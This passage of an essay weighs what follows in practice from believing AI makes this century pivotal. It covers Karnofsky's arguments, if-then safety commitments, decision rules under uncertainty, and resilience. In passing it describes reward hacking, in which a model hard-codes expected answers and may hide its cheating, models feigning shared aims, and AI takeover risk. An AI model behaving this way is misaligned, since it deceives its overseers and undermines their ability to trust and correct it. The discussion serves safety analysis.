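# What Follows in Practice from Believing AI Makes This Century Pivotal

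## What does the belief claim, and when would it matter for what we do?

The pivotal-century belief is that artificial intelligence developed this century will largely settle how humanity's long-run future goes. Parts of it are older than the present AI boom. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and Nick Bostrom, who thirty years later described machine superintelligence as probably the last challenge humanity will ever face. The best-known statement of the belief is the 2021 *"Most important century" series* on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

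Many people who hold the belief and draw practical advice from it come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good. The belief is only a claim about how the world will go, so it can't support their advice on its own.

### The 2021 thesis

Karnofsky's argument starts with economic growth. Through most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. This feedback loop broke about two hundred years ago because extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore it by doing essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Karnofsky calls such AI systems PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement." A richer economy could run more of them, and they would produce more ideas, which would make the economy richer still.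 Karnofsky notes in *The "most important century" blog post series* that in standard growth models, full automation of innovation sends productivity to infinity this century. In a physical world, that can only mean very fast progress until it meets some hard limit.

The historical half of this argument is weaker than the theoretical half. Researchers still argue over whether the record shows one long acceleration or a few separate jumps. In an appendix to the Cold Takes series, Karnofsky calls the fit with acceleration "reasonable (though ambiguous)" and thinks his case would be somewhat weaker without it but would still stand.

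PASTA would be one form of transformative AI, which is AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky describes two stranger developments that might follow. One is "digital people", fully conscious people who exist as software and can multiply by copying. The other is AI systems that pursue aims of their own. Either might replace humans as the main force in world events, and might also spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years.

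He makes two claims about this. The modest one is that this century is the last chance for humans as we know them to shape the handover to whatever comes next. The bolder one is that the handover will also determine the character of a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it came, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in events, and if that happened, at least an even chance that their successors could build the billion-year civilisation. Multiplying these figures gives about a third for the modest claim and a sixth for the bolder one. Karnofsky's own range was 15–30%, with the bolder claim at the low end and the modest one at the high end. He therefore thought both claims, taken literally, were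 more likely false than true. He used the phrase "most important century", which he made famous, for both, and says in the Cold Takes appendix that he chose it largely as a wake-up call about the stakes.

The dates relied most on a method called biological anchors, which estimates when someone could afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do. It gave about a 50% chance by 2055. Another method, which deliberately considered only how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky conceded that no field of experts studied the question and that the people discussing it were a small, homogeneous and insular group. He thought this was a reason to look hard for flaws, but not to wait for a consensus, because the AI might arrive before one formed.

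Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, known as timelines, now range from next year to the middle of the century and beyond. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the same group of forecasters, puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at around 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. Longer estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April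 and May. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI outperforms strong professionals across desk work, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

The milestones differ, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable, but most of the probability falls within this century. People still disagree about whether we have months or decades to act.

### Important times and influential times

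A time can be pivotal even if nobody living in it can steer it. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape humanity's entire future but could not have known about it. The moment was pivotal, but that gave the hunter-gatherer no reason to do one thing rather than another.

To capture what is missing, MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a donor has a 60% chance of making the right choice, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, the expected value is 0.6. Someone who understands the problem better and has an 80% chance of choosing rightly would get 0.8 from the same money, so the donor does better by handing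 it over, as long as doing so loses less than 0.2 in value. On this definition, knowledge is part of influence. The hunter-gatherer scores low because they lack it. A person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and had the chance to talk him out of politics, scores very high, whether or not they took the chance.

Influence also varies from person to person. MacAskill points out that a rural farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that might make the present influential for others, so whether the present is influential makes no practical difference to that farmer. So even if this century is pivotal, most people might have nothing special to do about it.

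Karnofsky sees the gap too. He writes in the Cold Takes summary that people alive now can have a huge impact "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions", and calls this a big "if".

Karnofsky and MacAskill disagree about how much the word "most" matters. Karnofsky thinks that little depends on it: if something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now, his series was still right about what deserves attention. MacAskill thinks that the ranking matters, because if a later time will be more influential than ours, an altruist could send resources to it. Both points seem right, but over different timescales. Nobody can save up for an event five billion years away, whereas a fund started today could plausibly still exist in 2200. MacAskill grants that the relevant comparison is with times we can pass resources on to, perhaps the next thousand years.

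### Extinction risk and lock-in

MacAskill describes two worldviews that might support the idea that a particular time is influential. Both rest on the assumption that most of what matters lies in the very long-run future, but they lead to rather different recommendations about what to work on.

The "time of perils" view, named with a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is in a period of unusually high extinction risk. The period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon make it worse. The danger should fall within a few centuries, either because people become wise enough to manage their technology or because they have spread to other planets and no single disaster can reach them all.

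Whether the risk is expected to fall matters as much as how high it is now. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no very long future to protect, and getting through this century gains only a little more time. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, people's efforts may be better directed at that century. And if the risk is high now but nothing can lower it, the view is, in MacAskill's words, "of historical interest".

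The "value lock-in" view is that some coming technology will let whoever is alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates it most closely with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think the technology is AI more intelligent than people. An AI that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, until it could do what it wanted with the accessible universe. The outcome would then depend on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The aims of whoever controls the AI would determine the future if alignment succeeded, and the AI's own aims would if it failed.

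Many emperors would have liked to keep their societies from changing, but none succeeded. Karnofsky gives these reasons in *Weak point in "most important century"*: rulers die, new generations hold different values, governments cannot watch everyone, and droughts and shortages disrupt the social order. Advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles. Digital people need not age, and whoever runs their computers could monitor everything and restore a saved copy whenever something began to change.

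Competition is the obstacle that technology does least to remove, because a government with total control at home can still be attacked from abroad. Karnofsky suggests that competition might end too, if a lead of a few months in AI turned into the equivalent of centuries of scientific advantage, or if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy and kept to the agreement. He admits that this part of his series is under-developed, but thinks most of his thesis holds without it, because humans would still face their last chance to shape the handover.

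The choice between these views affects what to aim for. On the time-of-perils view, nearly everyone shares the goal of human survival. For people who worry about lock-in, survival isn't enough, because humanity could survive under a permanent tyranny. They also have to ask whose values would last and whether anyone's should, and there is no similar agreement on that. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, though he allows that some kinds, such as permanent protection of human rights, could be good. AI that doesn't act as its developers intended is a concern on both views, since it might kill everyone and then spread its own aims across the galaxy.

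### What else has to be true

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, endorsed much of Karnofsky's argument in *This could be the most important century*. It wrote "We're not yet sure" about what the argument implied in practice, then listed a few priorities that seemed helpful. The hesitation makes sense because any practical conclusion needs further premises, and a person can accept the belief while rejecting any of them.

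- People can affect the outcome. A transition that runs its course whatever anyone does would be a subject for historians. The premise also has to hold for the particular person taking the advice, as the case of the farmer shows.
- They can tell which way their actions push. Karnofsky himself says of many possible actions that it is hard to know whether they would make things better or worse. In its extreme form this doubt becomes cluelessness, an uncertainty about distant effects so deep that no action ranks above another.
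- Acting now beats acting later. MacAskill thinks that altruists should generally invest instead, partly because later people will know more. Short timelines count against waiting, but nobody knows that the short timelines are right. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.
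- Future people count for enough to justify the cost. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Karnofsky reaches something like it by holding that all persons matter equally and that far more of them will live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations.

The case for acting depends heavily on the premise about direction, that we can tell which actions help and which harm. Suppose an action will either gain or lose a stake V, and the chance of a gain is p. The expected value is then pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. At p = 0.5 this is zero, however large V is. At p = 0.51 it is 2% of V, which is still enormous if V is the whole future of civilisation. Proponents who think they are even slightly better than chance at telling help from harm will therefore see a strong reason to act. Someone who thinks they are no better than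 chance won't see that reason, even if they agree with the proponents about everything else.

Practical advice depends least on the premise about future people. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarizes talks and an interview that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave that month. Christiano estimates a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and he sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months. Anyone who finds estimates like these even roughly credible has ordinary reasons to care, because the people in danger are already alive. Cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save about 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation, without counting anyone not yet born.

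Someone who cares only about the living might still disagree with a longtermist over how long to wait for safer AI. A longtermist would readily accept a fifty-year delay in exchange for a small reduction in the risk of losing everything. A seventy-year-old who hopes AI will produce new medicines could reasonably think that is too long to wait.

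## Why did its best-known advocate ask for vigilance and not a plan?

Karnofsky ended the 2021 "most important century" series with *Call to Vigilance*, which asked readers to be vigilant instead of making a campaigner's usual request, such as to sign a petition or give money. He wrote that too many questions were still open about which actions would help and which would do harm.

He also thought the usual emotional reactions were wrong here. People who spot a chance to build a billion-dollar company get excited and go for it, but in his view, people who decide that this could be the most important century should feel slightly sick and sit down to think. He himself felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", which he admitted was hard to spread. He compared himself to a passenger on a plane speeding down a runway who would love to tell the others where it is going, but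 doesn't know.

He warned readers against rushing to "do something" and then moving on. Instead he asked them to learn about AI, about science and technology generally, and about the relevant parts of policy and national security. He asked them to move their careers towards relevant work when they had the chance, and to meet others who shared their concern, because he believed such contacts had led many people into high-impact work. He also asked them to take any robustly helpful action they came across, meaning one that looks beneficial under all or most plausible views of how AI will develop. The only thing readers could do immediately was fill in a form about their skills and interests, so that he and his colleagues could find them later.

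### What waiting is worth

Vigilance here means taking the robustly helpful actions available now and otherwise preparing to act well later. Whether this is better than acting at once depends on what is gained by waiting.

Suppose a campaign for a new AI law has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Launching it today has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Now suppose a year of research could determine whether the law is good with 80% accuracy. There is a 48% chance that the law is good and the findings are favourable, and an 8% chance that the law is bad and the findings are favourable anyway. Waiting, and campaigning only if the findings are favourable, has an expected value of 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 40. This is double the value of launching today because the campaigner will usually find out if the law is bad and drop the campaign.

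The advantage of waiting shrinks if the chance to act may expire. If there are even odds that legislators will have lost interest by next year, waiting is worth only 20, the same as launching today. The advantage also depends on mistakes being hard to undo. If legislators could repeal a bad law after it had done only 10 units of harm, launching today would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. The campaign would be worth trying even after an unfavourable verdict, since 0.12 × 100 − 0.32 × 10 is still positive. The research couldn't change the decision, so there would be no reason to wait for it.

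Preparation also makes later action more valuable. Learning how a ministry works or earning the trust of the people in it takes years, so someone who begins when the crucial vote is announced will be too late. A vigilant person therefore puts off the irreversible commitment but starts preparing immediately.

Karnofsky sympathizes with people who would rather not plan ahead. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he says that adapting to events as they happen is usually right. If he thought it would work for AI, he would be tempted to spend his time on other problems. But he thinks AI might go from near-human ability to advancing science extremely fast within months or years, which could leave no time to adapt.

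This is a good reason to prepare, but it also limits how long anyone can keep preparing. Karnofsky's 2021 timelines allowed decades for learning. Anyone who now accepts the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues has very little of that time left.

### From four headings to 39 projects

By 2023 Karnofsky had more definite advice. The interview with Wiblin and Harris sets out a playbook with four parts:

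- Alignment research, which he considered the most important problem but not the only one.
- Standards and monitoring, so that nobody releases a dangerous AI system without knowing it. People with quite different worries about AI could all agree to measure the risks.
- A successful and careful AI company. It could pay for safety research on the most capable models, influence regulation, and use the first very powerful systems to make later ones safe. Karnofsky warned that such a company could also do a lot of harm by leaving everyone less time, and said he was not telling people to go and start one.
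- Information security. If thieves obtain a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, they may be able to remove its safeguards.

He has a conflict of interest on the third item, as he points out. His wife is president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its day. He started working there full-time in January 2025.

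In an 80,000 Hours interview published that October, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 well-defined projects. He called the question of what to do the "lamest part" of his 2021 series. He recalled that in 2016 people worried about AI could theorise about alignment, raise awareness or recruit others, but seldom found out whether any of it had worked. He said they could now join an organisation, take on a defined task and see whether they had succeeded.

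One of Karnofsky's examples concerns "reward hacking", in which a model cheats to make a task look finished. A model asked to write a program might type in the expected answers so that the program only appears to work. Researchers can tell the model that such tricks are allowed during training but forbidden when people use it for real work. They hope that training then won't reward the model for disobeying. Afterwards they can count how often it cheats, and he says the method apparently works to some extent. Other projects on the list include training deliberately malign models to study them, giving AI models a way to end conversations, and stockpiling protective masks against pandemics.

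Some of the information that a vigilant person was waiting for has arrived. Researchers can now study misbehaviour in real models, which they could only theorise about in 2016. People have more to work on, but doubt about which work helps has eased much less. A team that has reduced cheating doesn't necessarily know that it has reduced the danger, because, as Karnofsky notes, the model might have learned to hide its cheating. A measurable result also doesn't settle whether it was right to do the work at a company that critics accuse of speeding up the race.

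### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

An organisation can be vigilant too, by naming in advance the observation that would make it act. Karnofsky helped develop this idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer that makes an if-then commitment agrees to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing or developing models if it needs more time to provide them.

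His main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure even determined users couldn't get this help, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Until it could do both, the developer shouldn't release the model or even store it.

Such a rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on timelines. People who expect the capability soon also expect the protections soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than some testing.

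The testing is hard because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices basic equipment and the AI model and see whether they could produce and release a weapon. Instead, evaluators use harmless substitutes or ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from dangerous. Evaluators learn much less from a pass, because the model might still fail at the real task. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections start when a model seems to be getting close to dangerous.

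### How the commitments have fared

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar. The frameworks varied in firmness. OpenAI's at that time ruled out releasing a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, or developing one further if it scored above "high". Google DeepMind decided on protections case by case.

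There is some evidence that these policies changed what companies did. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to "jailbreak", or talk into breaking their rules, on chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from busy people across the company, and he doubts they would have given it without a public goal. He is an insider judging his own project, though he also says he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

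The triggers worked less well. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty the "grey zone". He now thinks he was wrong to expect that a model would visibly cross a line early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act.

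The next level of protection caused more trouble because people generally understood it to require security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Concluding that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have done the company great damage. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models fell short of the threshold. Commitments like this can therefore give a company a motive to misread the evidence about its own models.

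Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on February 24, 2026. It dropped the implied promise to pause even if other companies did not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update so far. The old requirements became recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself promised to report regularly on the risks of its models, move towards outside review, and publish a roadmap of safety goals that it could realistically reach.

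Critics saw a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had never meant for companies to stop while reckless rivals carried on, and that METR's original proposal had an escape clause for that situation. Before joining Anthropic, he had argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that companies should release such policies early and then improve them.

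His own record seems fairly consistent, since the Carnegie article also describes escape clauses. But he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a firmer promise, and those who relied on it have a fair complaint. Outsiders can at least learn from an escape clause when a company may proceed, but they can't count on that if the company can also rewrite the whole policy.

Anthropic kept revising the policy, issuing four more versions by July 8, 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. The company has also met at least one of the roadmap's goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, about three months before the deadline.

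Then in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. He also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause under stated conditions, the company slowed down at its own discretion. That is better than not slowing down, but outsiders couldn't have predicted it from the policy and can't rely on it happening again.

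### Is vigilance an excuse for watching?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a version of this objection. If people had written down their triggers in 2020, they might well have said that companies should pause once an AI model showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. Someone who promises to act on a warning sign can always decide, when it appears, to wait for a clearer one.

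One reply is that triggers chosen in 2020 would have been guesses. A model that deceives a researcher in a test may be far too weak to do any damage, and people were waiting partly to learn this. Karnofsky could also point out that he asked people to prepare as well as watch, and many of the 39 projects need people who have prepared.

I think the objection still has force, at least against anyone whose preparations never lead to anything.

 

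By June 2026 even Amodei, a supporter of preparation, thought it had fallen short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on steps that keep options open and make it possible to react quickly later, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. These steps had seemed to be all that was possible, but he concluded that they "are not enough".

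Karnofsky's own conditions for stopping are imprecise. Speaking for himself in the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he would pause if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That is a sensible question, but answering it requires a political judgement at the time. No test result would oblige him to stop, and anyone outside the company would find it hard to show that he should have.

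## Which actions are said to help however things turn out?

While staying vigilant, people can do one thing right away, which is to take robustly helpful actions. Karnofsky needed this category because people who share his belief often want opposite things. His Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes a caution frame, in which the main danger is building transformative AI too fast or carelessly, and a competition frame, in which the main concern is who builds it first. Speeding up a well-meaning AI company looks vital under the competition frame but harmful under the caution frame. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both, so he looked for actions worth taking under either.

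An action can help however AI develops and still not be a good use of anyone's time. Planting a tree in the local park, for example, probably does a little good whatever happens. People who study decisions under uncertainty therefore usually look for actions that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

### Choosing without good probabilities

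Philosophers and policy analysts speak of "deep uncertainty" when people can list several plausible outcomes but can't say which are likelier, or know only that they don't know what might happen. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* how to make long-term policy under such uncertainty.

The standard answer to uncertainty is still to maximise expected value. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy, using the best guesses we can make about the probabilities. But a policy that looks best on one set of guesses may look catastrophic on another set that fits the evidence equally well. This problem is extreme for AI. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that alignment problems will drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

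Three well-known rules try to do without probabilities:

- Best worst case, or maximin. Find the worst result each action could have, and choose the action whose worst result is least bad.
- Smallest maximum regret, or minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what an action achieves in a scenario and what the best available action would have achieved there. Choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.
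- Robust satisficing. Decide what counts as good enough, then choose the action that achieves it across the widest range of scenarios. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose this as a replacement for maximising when the probabilities are too uncertain to trust.

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, built a method called Robust Decision Making around ideas like these. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert

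used it in 2000 to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. They ran a computer model of the economy on 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions and measured each policy's regret. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. In the method's last step, analysts search for assumptions under which the recommended policy fails, so that they can improve it.

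Karnofsky's list is one well-informed person's judgement about a handful of scenarios, not the result of such modelling. A small example shows how much can depend on the details.

### Three actions in three scenarios

Suppose a donor can support only one of three things: faster AI development by a country or company they trust, alignment research, or public resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. The payoffs in this table are invented and show how much better or worse the world becomes than if the donor did nothing.

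| Action | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy, but power is concentrated | Slow, ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up one's own side | −100 | 80 | 10 |
| Fund alignment research | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Build public resilience | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Speeding up AI development is very harmful if alignment is hard, because it leaves less time to solve the problem, but it helps a great deal if the main danger is that a tyrant will develop powerful AI first.

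A donor who thinks the three scenarios equally likely gets an expected value of about −3 for speeding up, 28 for alignment research and 15 for resilience, and so funds alignment research. Another donor gives the scenarios probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, in the table's order. The expected values are then 41, 19.5 and 16, so this donor chooses speeding up. If the second donor raised the probability that alignment is hard above about 21%, keeping the other two scenarios in the same proportion, alignment research would again have the highest expected value. Karnofsky's survey respondents gave estimates both far above and far below that figure.

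The worst results are −100 for speeding up, 5 for alignment research and 10 for resilience, so someone who wants the best worst case chooses resilience. The largest regrets are 160 for speeding up, 60 for alignment research and 65 for resilience, so someone who wants to minimise regret chooses alignment research. Resilience has a regret of 65 because it yields 15 in the scenario where speeding up would have yielded 80. A satisficer who counts 10 as good enough chooses resilience, which reaches 10 in all three scenarios, while the other two actions reach it in only two each.

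Alignment research and resilience are both robustly helpful in Karnofsky's sense, since all their payoffs are positive. The rules still give different answers about which to fund, so a donor can use a list like his to see what seems safe to support, but not to decide what to fund first.

Suppose resilience is useless if alignment is hard, because no defence that people build can hold off an AI much cleverer than they are. Its payoff in that scenario then falls from 10 to 0, and the other numbers stay the same.

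| Rule | Choice with the original payoffs | Choice after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, equal odds | Alignment research | Alignment research |
| Best worst case | Resilience | Alignment research |
| Smallest maximum regret | Alignment research | Alignment research |
| Robust satisficing, 10 is good enough | Resilience | Three-way tie |

The tie is worrying because speeding up ranks level with the others despite the −100. Robust satisficing, in this simple form, counts how often an action falls short and ignores by how much. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that one could treat it as a minimum requirement and choose among the actions that meet it on other grounds. A donor might then rule out speeding up because its worst case is so bad. The result also depends on the threshold. If the donor had required 20 instead of 10 in the original table, alignment research would have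 ranked first, because it would have passed twice and the others only once each.

Regret has a different weakness. An action's largest regret depends on which other actions are available, so adding an option the donor would reject can change their choice among the others. Suppose the original table had a fourth action, such as paying ordinary businesses to adopt AI, with payoffs of −50, 0 and 80. Its largest regret is 110, so nobody following the regret rule would choose it. But its payoff of 80 in the slow scenario raises the largest regret of alignment research from 60 to 75, while that of resilience stays at 65, so under the regret rule the donor should now switch from alignment research to resilience.

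Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard of "good enough" to the regret-based one that RAND's analysts usually use. They also think regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe. If every available action ended in extinction, each would have a regret of zero, even though extinction would be just as catastrophic.

They are less sure how to answer another objection, that robust satisficing implicitly relies on probabilities. Counting scenarios gives each one equal weight. In the three-way tie, "alignment is hard" could be split into two scenarios, one where people notice the problem in time and one where they don't, with the same payoffs in both. Alignment research would then pass in three scenarios out of four and the other options in two, although nobody has learned anything about AI. They also can't appeal to a track record, because nobody has yet seen how decisions made this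 way turn out over centuries.

Therefore, none of the rules can guarantee that an action is robust. They are more useful when used to search for the scenario that would change one's mind, as in the last step of the RAND method.

### Karnofsky's four candidates

Alignment research comes first on the Cold Takes list. Karnofsky's examples include training AI systems on human feedback, working out how they reason, and stopping them from making terrible mistakes on images designed to fool them. He thinks this work could reduce the risk of misaligned AI, or at least show how large it is, which would help people decide between caution and competition.

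People who disagree with him about the future have since endorsed it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, brought together two groups. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues think AI will probably transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect it to bring change gradually, as electricity did. Both groups want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and investment in aligning present and future systems. Because the groups disagree about so much else, their agreement is better evidence than one author's opinion that these actions would help however things turn out. It doesn't show that they would spend the same amount on alignment.

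Concentrated power should worry supporters of alignment research, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to a dictator than one that doesn't. Karnofsky generally ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome, but he says in a footnote that a future run by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse. If such people were going to control the first transformative AI, the world might be better off if alignment failed. This is a weak reason to stop the research, since it depends on that particular kind of person leading AI development, but a stronger reason to care who will use the results.

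Karnofsky's second candidate is strategic research into when transformative AI will arrive, whether its abilities will jump or climb gradually, and what a government should do if it gets there first. Such research could do harm because several decision-makers would respond to it, whereas a sensible person deciding alone could ignore any finding that didn't help. Suppose researchers proved that alignment was easy and that a six-month lead would be decisive. Two rival governments would each have a strong reason to race, or even to attack before the other pulled ahead, and both might have been safer not knowing.

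The third is helping governments and societies become "well, nicer", meaning more inclusive and more likely to put thoughtful people in charge. Karnofsky couldn't say whether it would be good for any particular country to lead in AI, but he thought better government would be an improvement in whichever country led. This help might well achieve nothing, because changing a political culture usually takes decades, and a humane government that loses control of its AI is no safer than a cruel one. It could do harm if a country became more careful about AI while a harsher rival did not, and the rival then developed advanced AI first. The advice is also hard to apply, because almost everyone in politics believes they are making their country nicer.

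The last item on Karnofsky's list is spreading ideas and building a community. He wanted more people, particularly in AI companies and governments, to expect radical change, take the alignment problem seriously and care about the whole world's future instead of profit or national advantage. They would be well placed to act once it became clearer what to do. But people may accept only the first of these ideas, and someone who learns only that AI may be the most powerful technology in history has a strong reason to build it quickly. Karnofsky expected people to drift towards competition, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared disaster and often more profitable. Community-building is therefore the least robust item on his list, because its effect depends on which ideas people take from it.

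### Preparing society for whatever comes

Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience a central proposal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. In the Institute's later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet, when self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds could knock out major shopping websites. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying people to report flaws and getting better at fixing them, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies. Against biological weapons, they want better screening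 of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures count as robust because they would work whether or not an attacker used AI.

The alternative is to keep dangerous AI models away from people who would misuse them. Kapoor and Narayanan think this relies too much on a single barrier, because publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. If that barrier fails and society has prepared no other defenses, the damage will be greater.

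Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that alignment is only one of the defences against AI risk and that resilience is the most neglected. They were announcing a new organisation to work on resilience, so they have an interest in saying this. But Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar point, that there is ambitious discussion about building and aligning AI systems but little about preparing society to absorb them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also calls for resilience across all areas of society.

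Kapoor and Narayanan partly blame American government for the neglect of resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Donors should also temper their enthusiasm, since they can't easily get thousands of hospitals to update their software, though they could hire an alignment researcher next month. They could at least start by finding out where a country is weakest, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for doing so.

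Governments that care mostly about winning also have a reason to invest in resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that developing advanced AI is a sprint followed by a marathon. The winner of the sprint gets a stream of benefits, which accidents and misuse reduce, so a country that loses the sprint could still end up ahead if it manages those problems better. Jackson considers four scenarios and finds that resilience matters more as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily. However, he deliberately places his scenarios between radical abundance and cataclysm. The argument therefore shows that resilience helps across the middle of the range, while people who believe AI makes this century pivotal worry mostly about the extremes.

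The case for resilience is much weaker at the catastrophic end. In the Asterisk article, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues say they expect ways of controlling AI other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. Strengthening society is different from controlling an AI system, but the same worry applies, because even excellent security won't protect a hospital from an opponent that can outthink everyone who designed it. The table shows this as the change from 10 to 0. People who think the catastrophic scenario is realistic can still support resilience for the other scenarios, but they shouldn't treat it as a substitute for alignment research.

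Some measures under the same heading don't belong on a list like Karnofsky's, because they aren't meant to help in every scenario. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, separates interventions that help whatever path AI takes from those that assume AI stays under human control.

### Would fighting poverty do as well?

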